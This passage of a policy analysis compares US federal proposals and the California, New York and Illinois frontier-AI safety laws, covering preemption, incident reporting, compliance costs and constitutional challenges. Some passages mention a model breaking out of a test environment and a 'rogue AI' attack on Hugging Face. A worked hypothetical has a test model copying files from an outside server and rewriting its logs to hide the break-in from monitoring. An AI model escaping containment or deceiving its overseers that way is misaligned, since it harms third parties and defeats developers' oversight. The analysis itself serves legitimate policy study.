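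Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. It said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between that and preemption. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have strengthened them.

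Safety groups immediately criticized the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it would remove more protection than it added. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so many state laws.

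The three-year limit was a concession to critics like these, but it made the draft less useful to companies that wanted a lasting national rule, because they could have spent three years adapting to federal law and then faced state regulation again.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft, revised them and introduced them as a separate bill on July 23. The sponsors presented it as a single standard for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

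The bill classifies developers by both spending and revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would count as large under the federal bill, but would have only a small developer's lighter duties under California's SB 53. The spending test closes much of the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded companies with little revenue.

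Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, as in Illinois. Their frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements, which SB 53 does not set. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write those requirements within 180 days.

Very large developers would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization, which would assess whether their safeguards were good enough. The organization could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. No state law in force requires this kind of assessment.

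The weakest part of the plan is the standard the verifiers would apply. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet reliably measure either the benefits or the risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research for millions of patients against a small, uncertain chance that the model would help someone start an epidemic.

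The bill would also let the secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying could reach $10 million a day for each violation. These terms are much more specific than those in California's November proposal for shutdown orders. The orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably prevent the government from using export controls for that purpose.

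Trahan's summary describes two kinds of reportable incident, loss of control and theft of model weights, and does not include California's condition that the incident cause death or injury. If the bill's text matches the summary, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it did not need to report the attack on Hugging Face.

In return for these duties, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But a court might read "new" to mean duties that states add after the federal bill passes, in which case the three existing laws would survive but the states could not improve them, even to fix the narrow definition of an incident.

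The bill preserves states' general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and state purchasing rules, so attorneys general could still sue over harmful chatbots. California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI does not obviously fall under any of the three blocked subjects. A developer would argue that the cap obstructs the federal plan, and whether that argument succeeded might depend on how the Under Secretary had used the new powers.

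LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

#### The Senate talks

In September, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary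 demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

These ideas closely resemble SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Two leading Republican senators were now discussing them as possible federal law, which suggests that opposing state regulation no longer meant opposing strict regulation.

The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing and verification. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the election.

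### One national rule or several state ones

Frontier AI crosses state borders more easily than almost anything else states regulate. A model trained in Texas can help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, regardless of what California requires. Most Americans live in states without a frontier AI law and could not vote for the legislators who wrote the three that exist. Congress represents all Americans, and its rules would apply to every American developer. Federal agencies also have weapons experts and classified information that state offices lack.

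The case for national authority is strongest in emergencies. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model while the Pentagon was using it to defend military networks, the company could not satisfy both governments. Federal officials could weigh the national consequences and negotiate a common limit with foreign governments. A single set of forms would also save companies from reporting the same event several times.

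But most of these arguments support passing a federal law, which Congress can do without displacing state laws. The conflict over a shutdown is a good reason to give the federal government final authority over shutdowns, but a much weaker reason to stop New York from requiring an incident report within 72 hours. The three frontier laws are also too similar to create much of a patchwork.

Supporters of state action can point out that the states acted while Congress did not. A preemptive law would replace rules that several governments can enforce with rules that depend mostly on one department. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that dependence by letting state attorneys general enforce its main requirements on developers, but the Under Secretary would still write the rules and license the verifiers. A president who disliked the law could appoint an Under Secretary who would write weak rules.

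States can also fix their mistakes sooner. Within months of the Hugging Face attack, California legislators were preparing to expand SB 53's reporting rules. Congress rarely revisits technology laws that quickly, and a weak federal rule that displaced state ones could last for decades, as happened with tobacco.

The best division of authority would probably give federal officials control over classified testing and emergency orders, set minimum duties for every developer, and let states add to those duties. Companies would still face some duplication, but that modest burden is worth accepting to have a second regulator when the first may fail to act. Congress could reduce the duplication by requiring states to accept a common report covering the same facts.

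### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and several members then moved toward letting stricter state laws stand. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption." The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. Trahan promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

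Three other House members released an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act the same day. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The White House had opposed Utah's attempt to set its own safeguards nine months before the outline's release.

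A federal floor would need a rule for deciding which state laws are more protective. A state law that gave companies 48 hours to report an incident would clearly be stricter than a federal law that gave them 72. The comparison would be harder if a state required companies to publish test results that federal law kept confidential, because publication would help outside researchers check a company's claims but might also help an attacker find a weakness. If the bill did not say who decides, companies and states would argue over each provision in court.

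Senate Democrats were also competing to show that they would act on AI. In a letter published on November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted support for outside evaluation and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would go further than the cap California's report had recommended the day before. He also proposed a select committee. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly.

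Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership post, replied with a plan to require independent evaluations and make developers liable. He would also create a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican votes plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the threat of a veto from an administration that favors light regulation could lead to a narrower law that dealt with the main risks without holding back innovation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees that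 as a good result, but most safety groups would probably prefer the existing, stricter state laws.

Trump might accept stricter duties for developers in exchange for overriding state AI laws, roughly the bargain in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Democrats have less reason to agree now that they will control which bills reach the floor of both chambers. They could instead offer him a federal law that leaves state laws in place, but that would give him little of what he has sought since 2025. A compromise might override only state laws that duplicate federal duties, or let the override expire after a few years, as the June draft did.

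Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected that the elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Developers cannot wait to see whether it does, because New York's law and the first duties under the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

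## What it means for a developer to answer to several states

From January 1, 2027, a company such as OpenAI will owe safety duties to three states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act share most of their wording, so a company can write one set of safety documents for all of them. But it has to report to three offices, and three attorneys general can sue it over the same mistake.

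### The three laws side by side

The comparison below follows the enacted texts. California's comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. The others come from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California |
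| Safety framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
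| Audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office fines companies that fail to register | Attorney general; the agency fines companies that fail to register |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
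| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

Near-identical laws are easy to mix up. In its comparison of frontier rules, CSIS says Illinois has the same 15-day deadline as California, but the final Illinois text sets the deadline at 72 hours.

The penalties add up because each state's duties apply in addition to the others'. A large developer that failed to report one incident could owe $1 million in each of the three states, or $3 million in total. If it had broken all three laws before, the maximum would be $7 million, or 1.4% of the annual revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large.

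### One escaped model, three states

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased frontier model. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, the developer's security team discovers that the model has broken out of the test and copied files from a software supplier's server in Ohio. Nobody is hurt, and the supplier spends $300,000 on repairs.

The company probably does not have to report this event to any state. All three laws share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident, and this event fits none of the parts. Nobody tampered with the model's own weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The company did lose control of the model, but that counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how the attack on Hugging Face went unreported for the same reasons.

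Now suppose the model also rewrote its activity logs so that the company's monitoring would miss the break-in. The fourth part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer in this way, if the test was not designed to provoke deception and the behavior shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk." If the company decides on Monday morning that the event qualifies, it has these deadlines:

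- Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general must have a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4.
- New York's office must have one by the same time, but only if the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A few engineers working on it in Manhattan would probably be enough.
- California's Office of Emergency Services must have one by February 16.

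The gap between the deadlines could grow, because California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, not when it has good reason to believe one occurred. If an internal investigation ended on February 12, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only then and had until February 27.

Finally, suppose the server belonged to a hospital, and the intrusion disabled equipment and injured a patient. This loss of control caused bodily injury, so it counts in all three states. If other patients were still in danger, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

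However, the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If patients were in danger but nobody had been hurt yet, and the model had not deceived its developer, arguably none of the three laws would require the company to report it. A responsible company would call the hospital anyway, but the laws were also supposed to cover companies that wouldn't.

#### If the definitions come to differ

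The three states' definitions match today, but a different office in each state will interpret them. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, and their decision does not bind New York or Illinois. A New York official could reasonably conclude that agents able to hide an attack show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definitions may also diverge soon, since California legislators plan to widen theirs and New York's office can try to require more reports by regulation.

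The company would then have to check the event against each state's definition and report it to every state whose definition it met. This would be a nuisance, but the company could still comply with all of them, because reporting to California breaks no rule in Illinois.

The simplest policy for a developer would be to send every report to all three states. Its lawyers might object, because a report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an attorney general could later quote that explanation as an admission. So if California widened its definition of such an incident, New York would not necessarily learn more than it does now.

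### How fragmented the rules are

Critics of state regulation often cite the number of bills. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, testified that New York alone was considering over 130 AI measures that September (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

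These totals include bills on subjects such as hiring software and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, so they are a poor measure of legislation on frontier AI. Only three states have enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Pending bills are better evidence that a patchwork could develop. CSIS found that a Massachusetts bill follows California's thresholds, but that a Michigan bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and more than $100 million for all their models over 12 months. A company with little revenue could therefore need an outside audit in Michigan but only have to make basic disclosures in California. The Michigan bill would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It was not close to passing when CSIS wrote.

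#### What compliance costs

The debate has produced strong claims about cost but few figures that apply to these laws. Thierer warned Congress about costly state mandates and cited two essays on the subject by Will Rinehart, but gave no figure from them. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cited a California legislative committee's estimate that AB 1018, a bill about discrimination by automated systems, could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate did not cover AI developers.

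Perault and Ramaswamy also cited a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. That difference is a good argument for sparing small companies, which the frontier laws mostly do.

Compliance appears to cost large developers a modest amount, by a rough calculation. If a company employed 20 people to comply with the three laws, at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large and a tiny share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The major developers were already doing some of this work by voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, as legislators in California and New York acknowledged in their bills' findings. The calculation leaves out the Illinois audit, which no company has yet had to buy, and the fees New York and Illinois charge.

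#### Signs of convergence

The enacted laws have become more similar. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe New York's switch to California's text as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect," in which other governments adopt California's rules. Axios reported that Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

The similarities extend to the European Union's code of practice and to voluntary industry commitments. CSIS attributed this to the fact that the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in each negotiation. It also cited Oxford researchers who found that companies' own safety frameworks closely matched the European code. A company that already has a framework for Europe should therefore need to add fairly little for Illinois.

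The California and Illinois legislatures evidently accepted the case for a single set of rules within their own states. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

Some conservatives accept the shared approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

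### Why companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere

Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. Developers have little reason to write public documents to a lower standard for some states, since anyone in Texas can read a framework posted for New York. A company that wrote a detailed framework for New York and a vague one for California would do extra work and invite awkward comparisons.

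The same applies to small differences between state laws. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which lets outsiders use software to check claims about many models. A company that prepares this file for Illinois has no reason to withhold it from anyone else.

The effect would be even stronger if a state regulated how companies train models. A large training run can take months, so a company would not train a separate model for each state. If one state required a particular safeguard in the model itself, which none of the three laws does, users everywhere would probably get it.

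Duties to file confidential reports don't spread from state to state in the same way. A company can report an incident to Illinois within three days and to California within 15, because the public sees neither report.

People in every state can read the redacted copy of the Illinois audit. If the auditor found that a company had broken its framework, California's attorney general would have a useful lead.

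### Whether the laws burden interstate commerce

The main constitutional objection to these laws rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade. Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set it out in detail. The firm invests in AI startups and helped fund the campaign against one of the RAISE Act's sponsors. xAI has made a Commerce Clause claim in court, though against Colorado's discrimination law. Trade groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and Tech:NYC have argued more about the laws' scope, deadlines and consistency than about the Constitution.

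Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court considered that test when it upheld California's pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Pork producers said the law would raise production costs by 9.2%, mostly in other states. Justices who found this burden too small to matter pointed out that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California or sell only to other states.

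Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers do not have these choices. A company cannot reliably keep its model out of New York, especially if it has published the weights, and it cannot write a safety protocol that covers only the risks in New York. It also cannot easily pass the cost on to customers who use the product for free. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig," but that training a model to meet one state's rules changes the product for everyone.

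Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and these objections fit that version much better than the final law. The earlier version could have stopped a company from releasing a model anywhere in the country. The final law requires a company to describe its own practices and report on them, which it can do without retraining the model. A company with more than $500 million in revenue also has paying customers. If the rough estimate of compliance costs is close to correct, the burden is well below what the Supreme Court allowed in *Ross*.

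A court would also have to consider the benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that protocols and disclosures are unlikely to make anyone safer, and nobody has yet proved that they do. But courts usually give legislatures a lot of latitude on public safety.

*Ross* does leave challengers an opening. Five of the nine justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that burden against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals. A judge might find it easier to weigh compliance costs against lives saved, so a challenger could get further in court than the pork producers did, but would still have to show that the costs were clearly excessive.

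Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that a state may not control business wholly outside its borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on this principle because it regulated the prices that drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states. New York reduced the risk of such a challenge by limiting its law to models with some connection to the state. SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer with no business in California could object to it. That is unlikely to matter soon, because the leading American developers are based in California or have many customers there.

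The constitutional argument would be stronger against a law that changed the product. For example, California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI could delay better models for customers in every state. California would then have to defend a much larger burden than the cost of writing reports.

### Whether anyone can read the reports

Thierer also objected that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to their federal counterparts. California's experience supports part of this concern. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called for more capacity to evaluate models. Forlini reported that the public comparison of OpenAI's framework with the company's reports on new models came from a private group, the Midas Project.

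The number of documents should be manageable. If six large developers each sent a summary of internal risks every three months, each state would receive 24 a year. Judging the summaries is harder, because an official has to work out whether the company ran the right tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results. Few people can do this, and AI companies can pay them much more than a state can.

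New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, so the offices that administer them do not have to compete with schools and roads for money. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the fee-funded office among the advantages of New York's act over SB 53, which has no such fee. Hiring still takes time, and New York announced its office's first full-time employee only about three months before the law was due to take effect.

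Even an expert official could do little about a worrying document. All three laws require officials to review developers' incident reports, but none requires them to review developers' summaries of internal risks. None gives the office that receives the summaries the power to order a company to stop a dangerous test. The official could alert the attorney general, who would need evidence that the company had broken a law.

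The states could save effort by sharing experts, since companies will probably send much the same summaries to each of them. New York's law lets its office share both incident reports and risk summaries with other governments. In California and Illinois, officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies," which might not include agencies in other states. Neither state's law gives similar permission for risk summaries, and under both laws only officials who need to know their contents may see them. Short amendments could allow sharing with other states under the same confidentiality rules.

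### People who cannot vote on the rules

About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois. If companies follow those states' rules everywhere, the other four-fifths are affected by the choices of legislators they cannot vote out. Frazier argues that this violates the equality of the states. He notes that Virginia had about 20% of the population at the country's founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware.

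This objection is weak against a disclosure law. A Texan loses nothing when California requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework, and can read the framework for free. The objection is much stronger against a rule that forces a developer to change or withdraw a product. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model, a hospital in Texas that used the model could lose it.

Thierer adds that the country cannot learn from state experiments if one or two large states in effect set the rule for everyone. A state that wants lighter regulation cannot test it if companies follow California's rules anyway. It is also harder to find out whether a strict rule works when no companies operate without it for comparison.

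Yet people outside a state can also suffer when it does nothing. In the example above, the developer is in California and the company it harmed is in Ohio. Ohioans cannot vote for the California legislators who decide whether to regulate the developer. They do help elect Congress, which can override state laws but has not done so.

Frazier suggests that states include expiration dates and regular independent evaluations in their AI laws. This would give legislators a reason to consider a law's effects on people outside the state before renewing it. None of the three laws expires, though officials in New York and Illinois must regularly report any changes they recommend.

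### How much an equivalent federal standard would help

New York's law, like SB 53, lets a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports if the state has approved it. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities.

Illinois goes further, because a developer that follows an approved federal standard would comply with the whole state act to the extent that it met that standard. But Illinois can approve only a standard that also requires independent audits comparable to its own. A federal reporting rule without audits might therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

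These provisions will spare companies little work until the federal government adopts a standard that qualifies. Even then, they would help least with the most demanding work, which is writing a framework and assessing models. A developer has to do both even if it has no incidents to report, and California and New York would still require them whatever the federal reporting rule required. Only the Illinois provision could remove most of the duplication, and only if Congress required audits, as the FRONTIER Act would.

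States could remove some of the duplication themselves by agreeing on a common incident report form and letting companies send it to all three offices at once. None of the three laws lets a company substitute a report filed with another state, although all three require almost the same information: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. A company that filed the common form within 72 hours would meet every state's deadline, except when somebody was in immediate danger.
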